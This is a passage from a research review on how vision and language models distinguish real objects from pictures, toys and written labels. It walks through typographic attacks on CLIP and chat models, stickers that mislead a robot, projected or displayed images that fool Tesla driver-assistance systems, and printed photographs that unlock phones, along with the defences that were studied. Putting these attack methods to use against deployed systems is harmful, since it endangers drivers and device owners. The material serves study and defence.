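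The specialised heads that Gandelsman and colleagues identify handle properties such as colour, texture, shape and location. None of them separates animals from toys or statues. But the heads were labelled from a list of descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, so a head that made this distinction could get the right label only if the list contained one. Detecting sepia is also different from detecting depictions, since a sepia photograph of a dog still shows a real dog.

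The same researchers tested whether CLIP relies on its location heads by replacing those heads' contributions with their averages. They used Waterbirds, a set of images that places photographs of water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies a water bird on land. The replacement raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%, while replacing ten random heads reached only 58% in the best of five attempts. CLIP had therefore been using the background to classify the bird. The effect was much smaller in the largest version of CLIP, where accuracy rose from 37% to 43%. One could disable the same heads and recompute the RoLA direction. If it then separated real things from lookalikes much less well, backgrounds would explain a good part of its success.

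In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) note that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different sets of features. They instead analyse the learned weights inside each head, which determine what information the head passes on. Their method splits the weights into directions, ordered by strength, and describes each with a few phrases. One direction corresponds to shades of red, another to late December, winter clothes and bare trees, and others to textures and backgrounds. Strengthening or weakening individual directions changed CLIP's behaviour, for instance by making it less sensitive to misleading cues. Because the method uses no images, a shortage of drawings in ImageNet can't bias it, though the choice of phrases still can.

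In other vision models, properties are less neatly divided among components. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, examined DINO, DINOv2 and several other transformers. They often found one component that encoded several properties, or several components that encoded the same one. In two of the larger models, no single component responded strongly to any property, but groups of components did. Disabling one "style head" in such a model might change nothing even if the model uses style, because other heads could compensate.

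Larger vision-language models that write answers seem to spread work across many attention heads while still depending heavily on some of them. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling heads one at a time suggests many heads share the work of passing image information to the text. *Head Pursuit* (2025) reports that intervening on just 16 or 32 selected heads significantly disrupted image classification in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Both experiments concern how the model identifies what an image shows. To apply them to depictions, researchers could disable the heads whose activity differs most between dogs and toy dogs, then ask the model whether the thing in the photograph could be hungry.

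## Written words taken for the things they name

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some neurons in OpenAI's CLIP respond to a thing, to drawings of it and to its written name. A neuron here is a single number in the network's activations, and it responds to an image if that number becomes large. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

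Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested that written words might mislead it. When the researchers stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* adds that the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. One of CLIP's neurons responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. OpenAI called these typographic attacks, though a label not meant to deceive could presumably cause the same mistake.

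Toys and drawings can mislead a network because they resemble real things. A note that reads "iPod" looks nothing like an iPod and is what Peirce called a symbol, connected with the device only because people use the word for it. CLIP had to learn that connection before it could mistake the note for an iPod.

### Concept cells

People have similar cells. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) describe a cell in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, even in costume as Catwoman, and to the letters of her name. Other such "concept cells" respond to spoken names. Concept cells are rare, making up about 5% of the cells that researchers have recorded in the human hippocampus.

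Choksi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with fMRI scans of five people looking at 50 photographs. As a group, networks trained on several kinds of input, such as images and text, matched the hippocampus better than vision-only or language-only networks. Differences between individual networks, such as CLIP and an ordinary image classifier, were not significant. The volunteers saw only photographs, so the scans can't show whether the hippocampus treats a name the way CLIP does.

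Someone who reads "Halle Berry" on a poster doesn't mistake the letters for the actress. Since a concept cell responds to both, the reader must tell them apart through activity elsewhere in the brain, probably including areas that respond differently to letters and faces. A shared response to a thing and its name is therefore not a fault in itself.

### Why a shared code needs a second signal

A shared code for words and the things they name is useful because someone who has read that a certain spider is venomous can apply this when they see one. Reading also helps CLIP with its training task, because the words on a book cover or a shop sign often appear in the caption too.

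A neuron that responds equally to a spider and to the word "spider" doesn't show by itself which is present, like CLIP's feature for both crashes and cartoons of crashes. Telling them apart requires a second signal, and whatever uses the embedding has to take that signal into account. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, for apples, iPods and writing on paper, and the apple with the note has the embedding (5, 6, 4).

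| Candidate caption | Caption embedding | Cosine similarity with the image |
|---|---|---|
| an apple | (1, 0, 0) | 0.57 |
| an iPod | (0, 1, 0) | 0.68 |
| an apple with a note reading "iPod" | (1, 1, 1) | 0.99 |

With only the first two captions, the classifier picks the iPod. The third number represents writing on paper, but it doesn't count toward either caption's score. Adding the third caption corrects the mistake without changing the image's embedding. The numbers are invented, but people experimenting with CLIP in 2021 found that better-worded captions made these errors much less common.

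Another approach is to tell the network which to represent, the object or the writing. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image network that takes an instruction in words along with the picture and adjusts its embedding accordingly. Telling it to ignore text made misleading notes less effective. The user has to know in advance whether the object or the writing matters.

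### How the word reaches CLIP's answer

CLIP's vision transformers process a summary token along with an image's patches. The token starts with no information about the image. Attention heads copy information into it from the patches, and its final state becomes the embedding that CLIP compares with the candidate captions.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced information about written words through the layers of five sizes of CLIP. They took photographs of 100 kinds of object and printed the name of a different kind somewhere on each. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the word probe was over 99%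 accurate in every model.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention went to patches with writing:

score = (attention to patches with writing) / (attention to all patches)

They added this up over 10,000 photographs with text along the bottom edge. In the smallest model, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers containing those heads.

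Hufe and colleagues then changed how much these heads attended to the patches. CLIP followed the misleading word less often when the heads attended less, and more often when they attended more. CLIP's answers therefore depend on the information these heads carry.

One of the heads also attends more to the image patches when an image contains writing. Given one photograph with added text and one without, its attention alone would identify the one with text about 89% of the time. Some of the supposedly text-free photographs that strongly activated it turned out to have watermarks or copyright tags. CLIP therefore has decodable information about the object, the word and whether any writing is present, but it can still answer with the word instead of the object.

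### Sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this mistake with real photographs. Nine people photographed objects next to sticky notes on which they had written unrelated words, such as a clock beside a note that read "taxi". The 1,162 images include 660 different objects and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made two more versions of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note, and in the other, they put the word back in a standard typeface.

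Researchers showed 99 CLIP-type models pictures of objects with a written note, and had each model choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Handwriting reduced accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed words by 36. OpenAI's original models did especially badly. One of the larger ones scored 99% with the writing covered and 40% with it visible. Guessing would give 50%, so with the writing visible this model chose the word on the note more often than the object's name.

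Accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction for thirteen models. These models were the least accurate when the writing was covered, and they came from the smallest training runs. The notes probably had little effect on them because they had barely learned to read, not because they could tell a word from the thing it names. Without them, the average drop in accuracy would be about 30 points.

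Other differences between models had more to do with training data than with size. Ten models with the same design but different training images scored between 68% and 92% with the writing visible. A model trained on one collection scored 89%, but the score fell to 71% when the collection was cut to images that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches for their captions. Westerhoff and colleagues think that this selection passes on the CLIP model's weakness. One possible reason is that CLIP gives high ratings to images that contain the words of their captions, so selecting by those ratings would favour images that a model can match to their captions by reading.

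The notes also had more effect when they took up more of the photograph. Models that divide images into smaller patches tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because small patches make handwriting easier to read.

### Switching off the reading heads

If a few attention heads carry the word into the summary token, disabling them should correct the mistake. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by their score and switched them off one at a time. They left a head off only if that improved accuracy on the misleading images, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point. Depending on the model, this disabled 4.5% to 10% of the heads and raised accuracy on the misleading images by 17 to 22 points.

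Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the heads without this trial and error. Their method picks many random directions in the space of a head's output. For each direction, it calculates how much the output would change if the head attended slightly more to a given patch:

influence = *a* × (*v* − *f*)

Here *a* is the head's current attention to the patch, *v* is how far the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and *f* is the average of *v* over all patches, weighted by attention. A head whose influence falls mainly on patches with writing is probably a reading head. The search needed only 1,280 images and took less than a minute per model.

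For one of their tests, the researchers used an image editor to add neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other writing to photographs. These are the averages for five CLIP models:

| | Original models | Reading heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary photographs | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct with misleading writing added | 57.7% | 77.0% |
| Answers that follow the writing | 34.0% | 10.1% |

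This recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by about half a point. The loss was larger when Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on recognising printed words, where accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points. The smallest model, for example, dropped from about 56% to 25% when choosing from a short list of words.

Disabling the heads is therefore a practical repair for a program that never needs to read. In a CLIP-based program that classifies skin lesions, misleading text reduced accuracy on one set of images from 84% to 62%, and disabling the heads raised it to 81%. The repair makes the word harder for the model to read, much as the weakest models in the sticky-note test seemed unable to read it, but does not teach the model that a word differs from the thing it names. Hufe and colleagues also tried finding the writing with a separate program and blurring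 it. In all five models, this worked better than disabling the heads.

### A robot that fetches the note

In *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), the mistake affects what a robot picks up. A simulated household robot had to find an object, such as a cup, and carry it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, so the robot would come across the sticker before the real object.

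The robot's standard software wouldn't make this mistake, because it recognises objects with a detector that doesn't respond to writing. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP so that the robot would represent others that rely on it. In the modified robot, the detector outlines each object and CLIP compares the outlined area with the name of the target. If the cosine similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot records that area as the target in its map.

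| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Without stickers: all attempts | 1,199 |
| Full success | 10 |
| Failure only at the final placement | 49 |
| With a sticker: attempts | 59 |
| Robot picked up the wrong thing | 40 |
| Wrong thing was the sticker itself | 37 |

The researchers tested stickers only in the 59 episodes that the robot had completed or nearly completed without them, since they couldn't blame a sticker for failures that would have happened anyway. In 40 of these episodes (67.8%), the robot took the wrong thing. It took the sticker in 37 of them and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three, because the writing was visible behind the knife. In seven episodes, the robot delivered the wrong thing to the destination.

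The 67.8% comes from less than 5% of the original episodes, with a robot that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable, so it is not a failure rate for household robots in general. The researchers describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, but they placed the stickers to be as visible as possible, facing the robot's expected path. The experiment does show that this kind of mistake can affect what a robot does. The robot sometimes saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for several seconds and then returned to pick it up, relying on its map without checking again.

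The similarity scores also show why a second signal is needed. Other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the real targets between 0.28 and 0.30. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, the stickers scored in the same range as the real targets, so no threshold could accept a cup and reject the word "cup". They suggest checking the outlined area for printed text and, if there is any, treating the match as doubtful until a second check confirms it. They also suggest viewing an object from several angles before adding it to the map, and running CLIP again just before the robot grasps. But the same CLIP model might well give the same wrong answer again if the writing is still legible.

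### Do chat models still make the mistake?

Westerhoff and colleagues also gave their photographs to vision-language models that answer questions. They asked the models what each photograph depicted and had them choose between the object and the word on the note. The CLIP model in the first row of the table processes images for LLaVA, a family of open chat models.

| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
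|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, as used in LLaVA | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP network, but the larger one makes far fewer mistakes. CLIP's output must therefore contain the information needed to recognise the object, even though CLIP usually gave the wrong answer when it compared the image with the captions itself. Such information can be present inside a network but affect the answer only when another component uses it. LLaVA's language model also receives information from the individual patches, which may be where it finds the object.

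A warning in the question not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference. Replacing LLaVA's CLIP network with one that had resisted the notes better didn't clearly help either.

Disabling the reading heads helped chat models much less than it helped CLIP. Liu and colleagues tried it on seven recent open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, using questions about images with misleading text. The original models answered 44% to 70% of the questions correctly, and disabling the heads added at most 1.7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call these gains substantial in their summary, which seems overstated. Chat models can use every image patch, so information about the writing probably reaches the language model by other routes.

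GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) made the mistake on only about 3% and 9% of the photographs, respectively. Today's leading models probably do at least as well when the object is clear and the note is ordinary. But choosing between two names is an easy test. A harder test would include questions about whether the object in the photograph could play music or how many iPods there are, along with some photographs containing both a real iPod and a note.

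The appearance of writing can help show that it is only a label. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 vision-language models on how text looks. The models read the words almost perfectly and usually identified their colour, but were poor at recognising font style. Larger models were not reliably better, but further training on a small set of artificial examples helped one open model considerably. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training data had left out font style, which is plausible, since captions seldom mention whether a word is in italics.

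Newer models also have trouble when two texts occupy the same place. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) used 300 images that each contain one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading. In the example behind the title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people read both texts completely in 96% of the images.

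The researchers tested six recent models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. At 512 × 512 pixels, most read the outlined text about as well as people did, but none read the shaded text correctly in more than 1% of the images, even when the instructions explained that there were two texts and how to look for the second. Given these instructions, some models did report a second text, but it was usually unrelated to the shading. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the same models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of cases.

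The result shows that a model can fail to report something it can recognise because something sharper is in the same place. It doesn't show that the iPod error persists, since these models weren't mistaking words for things. The experiment used only one style of lettering and two image sizes, so the effect may be weaker with other designs. For these images at least, giving a model both the large and the small version should let it read both texts.

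## Robots, cars and face locks that meet pictures in the world

A robot that reaches for a picture of a bottle isn't acting on the difference between a depiction and the real thing, even if a probe could detect that difference in its network. Cars and face locks test this too, because they have to respond to what is physically in front of the camera.

### A bottle on a screen

In *PointVLA*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot that packs laundry detergent from a conveyor belt. They replaced the detergent on the belt with a screen showing a photograph of it. From the robot's camera above the belt, the screen looked much like real detergent, though it looked clearly different to someone standing beside the belt.

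The researchers compared three vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Two of them, OpenVLA and DexVLA, received only ordinary colour images. Both tried to grasp the pictured detergent, and DexVLA kept trying after each failure. The third, PointVLA, also received a point cloud, which lists the 3D positions of points on the surfaces in front of a depth camera. It did not reach for the picture.

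PointVLA is DexVLA with the point cloud added. The part of DexVLA that generates movements has 32 blocks in sequence. The researchers tried skipping some of them while a robot folded shirts, and found that it could still do the task without up to five blocks in a row from the 11th onwards. They fed the point cloud into five of these less important blocks to disturb the rest of the network as little as possible. Since the two systems are otherwise so similar, depth information is the most likely reason they behaved differently.

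This is a small demonstration by the makers of the winning system, who don't say how many trials they ran. Nobody seems to have published a replication. OpenVLA's failure is weak evidence because it could hardly do the job with real detergent. In 11 ordinary packing attempts, it completed at least one of the five stages only three times. DexVLA did so nine times, so its failure with the screen is more informative.

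Even DexVLA may not have mistaken the picture for detergent, because robots of this kind also reach simply because they were trained to, whatever is in front of them. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test in which a robot was asked for one object and shown another, with 20 attempts for each combination. It concludes that training a network only to produce movements encourages it to grasp almost unconditionally. Another experiment by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained robots to pick up bread from foam 3 mm thick, then raised the bread by switching to foam 52 mm thick. The image-only systems pushed down to the old height, while PointVLA adjusted.

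An empty belt or a blank screen would have been a useful control, like the blank pages in the experiments with infants. PointVLA may have learned only to reach for things that stick up from the belt, which would be enough to explain its success.

### Projected pedestrians and displayed signs

This problem appeared earlier in cars. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected human figures onto a road at night, and road signs onto trees and other surfaces. Their paper, *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, reports that a Tesla Model X stopped for an image of a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, detected a projected sign and gave the driver the wrong speed limit. The study's abstract, published by the cryptology association IACR (2020), adds that projected images could also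 make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, simulated a digital billboard with a television in the middle of a campus road. The television played a McDonald's advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, stopped in the road.

The Tesla also had depth sensors. The researchers argue that the depth readings conflicted with the camera image, since the displayed sign had no depth, and that the car resolved the conflict by treating the sign as real.

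That argument is stronger for the projected pedestrian than for the stop sign. A real stop sign is itself a flat plate with a word on it, so flatness can't show that a sign is fake. A driver ignores the sign in the advertisement because nobody put it there to direct traffic. The remedy that Nassi and colleagues proposed in 2020 partly accounts for this, since their model examines a detected object's context as well as its surface and the light it reflects.

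A picture can cause the same problem by accident. *bAdvertisement* (2022), which is about road signs hidden in printed advertisements on buses and billboards, defines a "phantom" as a two-dimensional representation used to deceive a driver-assistance system. This definition excludes ordinary advertisements that happen to show a pedestrian. These experiments are several years old, and the first used a Model X with hardware that Tesla has since replaced, so they don't show how current cars would respond.

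### A wall painted as a road

A more recent test is better known but harder to interpret. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) describes a video in which Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, put up a wall painted to look like the road and sky around it. A Lexus with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser light, stopped in front of the wall, but a Tesla relying on cameras drove through it.

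Tangermann notes on the website Futurism that the Tesla also failed in simulated rain and fog. Rain and fog aren't depictions, so its failure at the wall may reflect a more general weakness.

People soon disputed whether the test was fair. George's updated article lists several problems, including that Autopilot appeared to be off during parts of the test, that Rober used more than one take, and that Luminar, which supplied the lidar car, promoted the video. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) objects that Rober engaged the system only at the last moment and did not show which software version was running. The site is favourable to Tesla, but its point about the version matters because Tesla's software changes quickly.

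Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. In an older Model Y with version 12.5.4.2, he had to brake to avoid the wall. A Cybertruck with version 13.2.8 stopped by itself. The two vehicles had different computers as well as different software, so it's unclear which made the difference. According to Tesla Oracle, Tesla's driving software was not using radar at the time, so the Cybertruck probably detected the wall with cameras alone.

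Movement is one way that cameras could do this. When a car approaches an object at speed *v* from a distance *Z*, the object's image grows at a relative rate of

*v* / *Z*.

To a car travelling at 40 miles per hour, or about 18 metres per second, everything on a wall 50 metres ahead, including any painted hills, appears to grow at about 36% per second. A real hill a kilometre away would appear to grow at less than 2% per second. All parts of a painted landscape therefore grow at about the same rate, while in a real one nearby things grow much faster than distant ones. The car's software can use this difference only if it compares successive images and gives movement more weight than appearance. The Cybertruck may have done so, or it may only have detected the edges of the wall.

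### Judging depth from one image

A single still image offers only pictorial depth cues, such as shading and overlap. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2026) tested whether vision-language models use these cues.

Each scene contained five similar objects, one nearer or farther away than the rest. The researchers changed the odd object's size so that, from one camera position, all five appeared to be at the same distance. They then added one or two cues at a time, for example by raising the camera so that farther objects appeared higher in the image. The models had to classify the odd object, often marked with a red circle, as closer or farther away. For comparison, the researchers tested Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates the distance of every point in an image.

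| Images | Average of the vision-language models | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 49% | 52% |
| One cue | 52% | 65% |
| Two cues | 53% | 74% |
| Real photographs with one or two cues | 54% | 97% |
| Real photographs with uncontrolled cues | 61% | 94% |

The 12 models scored between 47% and 56% overall, where guessing would give 50%, and the researchers conclude that none did better than chance. Changing the wording of the question affected the answers more than changing the cues. In early trials, the models almost always chose "not sure" when they could, which was arguably the right answer for models that couldn't tell the difference. The researchers removed that option because it made the results less informative.

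The only commercial models tested were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, small models from 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. When the researchers gave them worked examples that explained the cues, GPT-4.1-mini improved by about 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by about 4.

But a network that uses these cues well may be especially easy to mislead with a picture, because a skilfully painted road contains many of the same cues as a real one. Depth Anything V2, which did far better in this test than the vision-language models, makes such mistakes.

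*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) collects 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or gently curved surface. In one example, Depth Anything V2 correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when given the whole photograph, but predicted solid obstacles when given only a crop of the pattern. Five other depth networks also predicted relief that wasn't there.

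To measure false relief, the researchers used the fact that the estimated depth of a flat surface should change evenly across an image. (Strictly, this applies to inverse depth, which is larger for nearer points and is what Depth Anything V2 estimates.) For three neighbouring points with estimates *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, the second difference

*d*₁ − 2*d*₂ + *d*₃

is then zero. The values 10, 12 and 14 give zero, as a flat road should, while 10, 15 and 14 give −6, which indicates a bump. A score based on such differences was about 16 times higher for illusions than for edited versions without them.

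Nguyen and colleagues also count it as a failure when a network's estimate for the same surface changes after cropping. That seems too strict. If the crop removes the kerb, the bystanders and everything else that shows the road is flat, a person might also see a hole in it. The network's correct estimate for the whole scene is better evidence of its ability, because it shows that a single image can be enough when the surroundings are visible.

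### Two views, and the trouble with mirrors

Stereo matching measures depth with two cameras, much as a person does with two eyes. It calculates each point's distance from how far the point shifts between the two images, regardless of what a poster or screen depicts.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested this on 617 images of real scenes with printed pictures, paintings on walls or floors, and videos playing on screens. They also used Booster, an existing collection with many transparent and reflective objects. The table shows how often each system misjudged the shift between the two views by more than five pixels. The two collections differ in other ways, so comparisons between systems are safest within a column.

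| System | Pictures and screens | Booster: transparent surfaces | Booster: other surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (one image) | 30.6% | 50.9% | 19.3% |
| VGGT (several views) | 37.2% | 55.8% | 12.2% |
| RAFT-Stereo (stereo matching) | 3.0% | 47.5% | 8.6% |
| Yao and colleagues' combined system | 3.6% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Stereo matching was about a tenth as likely as Depth Anything V2 to make a large error on pictures and screens. Some of this advantage may come from training, since Yao and colleagues trained models on other illusions before testing them.

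VGGT's result is more surprising because it can compare several views, yet it did no better on pictures than a network given only one image. Yao and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards what each image appears to show. If so, VGGT resembles the Tesla that stopped for the stop sign, because both had access to evidence that the picture was flat but gave it too little weight.

Stereo matching fails on glass because the cameras see through it to whatever is behind. Mirrors are harder still, because the reflection in a flat mirror shifts exactly as a real room behind the glass would when the viewer moves sideways. Neither a second camera nor movement can therefore reveal the mirror by geometry alone. The viewer needs another clue, such as the mirror's frame, or has to touch the glass.

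The combined system uses a vision-language model to judge which depth estimate, single-image or stereo, is more reliable in each part of the scene. The model's instructions mention materials such as glass, where stereo matching often fails. This made large errors less common on transparent surfaces, but they still occurred at more than a third of points. On pictures, the system did about as well as stereo matching alone. General knowledge about materials therefore seems useful for deciding which estimate to trust.

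### A photograph in front of a phone

Face recognition compares the face in front of a camera with a stored one. A system that checks only for resemblance should accept a good photograph of the owner, so phones need a separate check that a living person is present.

Many phones still accept a photograph in place of a face. Speight, a smartphone specialist at the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that a printed photograph unlocked 133 of the 208 phones its laboratories had tested since October 2022. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from a consumers' association, which could unlock 92 of 133 phones with a photograph. It had tested those phones since June 2023, and all were still on sale.

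The exceptions solve the problem in two ways. Apple's Face ID projects thousands of invisible dots onto the face and uses them to build a depth map. According to Biometric Update, this depth sensing makes iPhones generally immune to printed photographs. But a depth sensor isn't essential for rejecting a print. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones also resisted printed photographs, and Speight says they use a two-dimensional system with more advanced machine learning.

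Without a depth sensor, a liveness check has to rely on traces that printing or replaying leaves in the image. Paper and screens differ from skin in texture and colour, and can add fine repeating patterns. Some systems also look for natural movement, or for signs of life such as the slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. Movement is less useful against a replayed video, because the person in the video moves too.

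Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*, tested how well general-purpose models can do this. They showed 16 open vision-language models images from four collections of real faces, printed photographs and replayed videos. Each model had to give a score from 0 to 1 for whether the face belonged to a real person. The researchers measured performance with the average classification error rate:

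error = (share of depictions accepted + share of real faces rejected) / 2

A system that accepts everything or guesses at random has an error of 50%. The models' average errors ranged from 31% to 50%. Errors also varied greatly between collections. InternVL3-8B, one of the best models, had an error of 9% on one collection and 47% on another. All 16 models were fairly small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

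The researchers then looked for the information inside the models by training linear probes on the activations of 30 image networks. In a separate experiment, they adjusted the networks themselves. The second column below gives the average error on test images from the same collection as the training images, and the third gives the error on test images from a different collection.

| Method | Same collection | Other collections |
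|---|---|---|
| Asking InternVL3-8B, without training | 31.3% | – |
| Linear probe on a CLIP network | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| Linear probe on InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| Adjusting the image network from LLaVA-NeXT | 0.4% | 19.8% |

A probe can detect almost perfectly whether a face is real on a familiar collection, but the same kind of probe is wrong nearly a third of the time on an unfamiliar one. It has probably learned more about particular cameras, screens and lighting than about what generally distinguishes a living face from a picture.

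The face results suggest that a change of camera or setting can matter a great deal even when the kind of object stays the same. We should therefore be cautious about the direction from real things to lookalikes that Cohen and colleagues found in CLIP, since most of their accuracy figures come from a single collection of images.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B to answer questions about real and depicted faces, which cut its average error from 31.3% to 13.6%. The error was 3.2% on the collection that supplied the training images of depicted faces, but 26.6% on the hardest of the other collections. Training therefore made the model much better at reporting the difference, but not reliable in new conditions.

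### Solid lookalikes

Depth sensing works well against photographs because they are flat. A statue, a mask or a plastic detergent bottle has depth, so a sensor that measures only shape can't distinguish a good enough copy from the real thing. PointVLA would presumably try to pick up an empty bottle as readily as a full one. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues include three-dimensional masks among the threats to face recognition, although the collections they tested contain mostly prints and replayed videos.

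Whether a system needs to tell a depiction from the real thing depends on its task. Rober's video also included a child-sized mannequin, and the lidar car stopped for it. That was the right response, because a car should stop for a child-shaped object in the road without first checking whether it is alive. A phone shown a lifelike mask of its owner should stay locked until it detects a living person.

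## How language models represent fiction and fact

"Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and false of the real London. To interpret it correctly, a reader has to track both what the sentence says and where it is true, much as someone looking at a photograph of a dog is aware of both the dog and the paper. This can be harder with text than with pictures. A photograph of a print may show the print's border or some glare, but a sentence from a novel can be identical to one from a biography.

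Language models learn from both fiction and nonfiction. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite Alex Reisner's count of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA, about a third of which were fiction. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, and "Baker Street" is a good prediction after "Sherlock Holmes lived on" in both the stories and an encyclopedia article about them. A model could therefore complete the sentence without representing that Holmes never existed, though it would need that fact to predict other text, such as a list of detectives who really worked in London.

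Research on this question often mixes four classes:

| Class | Example | Would the model have met it in training? | Real or true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Eton College | Yes | Yes |
| Known fiction | Hogwarts | Yes | No |
| Newly invented | Merrowgate Library | No | No |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | The names, but probably not the claim | No |

A probe that separates Eton from the newly invented Merrowgate Library may detect only that the model has seen "Eton" before. Known fiction provides a better test. The model has seen both "Eton" and "Hogwarts", so familiarity can't explain how it separates them. Some researchers, however, use "fictional" for newly invented names.

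### Whether it could happen

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether language models represent how plausible an event is. It uses four categories, illustrated by chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) and yesterday (inconceivable).

For each pair of categories, they found a direction *v*, much as Cohen and colleagues did for lookalikes in CLIP. They calculated it by averaging the differences between matched sentences' activations at the final full stop. To decide which of two new sentences belonged to which category, they compared *a* · *v* with *b* · *v*, where *a* and *b* are the two sentences' activations.

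They tried this on eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters, using three other collections of sentences. Some contained new kinds of violation, such as a person about to be born with two wings. One collection paired sentences made of the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions matched or beat the usual method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The directions were much less reliable in smaller models.

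As models got larger or trained for longer, they first learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones. They learned to tell improbable events from impossible ones last, and young children struggle with this distinction too.

The directions also predicted how people judge borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues fitted a simple formula to people's answers and tested it on sentences left out of the fitting. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model:

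| "Someone is about to …" | People who called it possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Familiarity is unlikely to explain the directions, because the sentences used to find them are, according to an earlier estimate, about equally common in ordinary text across the four categories. There is also preliminary evidence that adding the directions to a model's activations changes what it writes.

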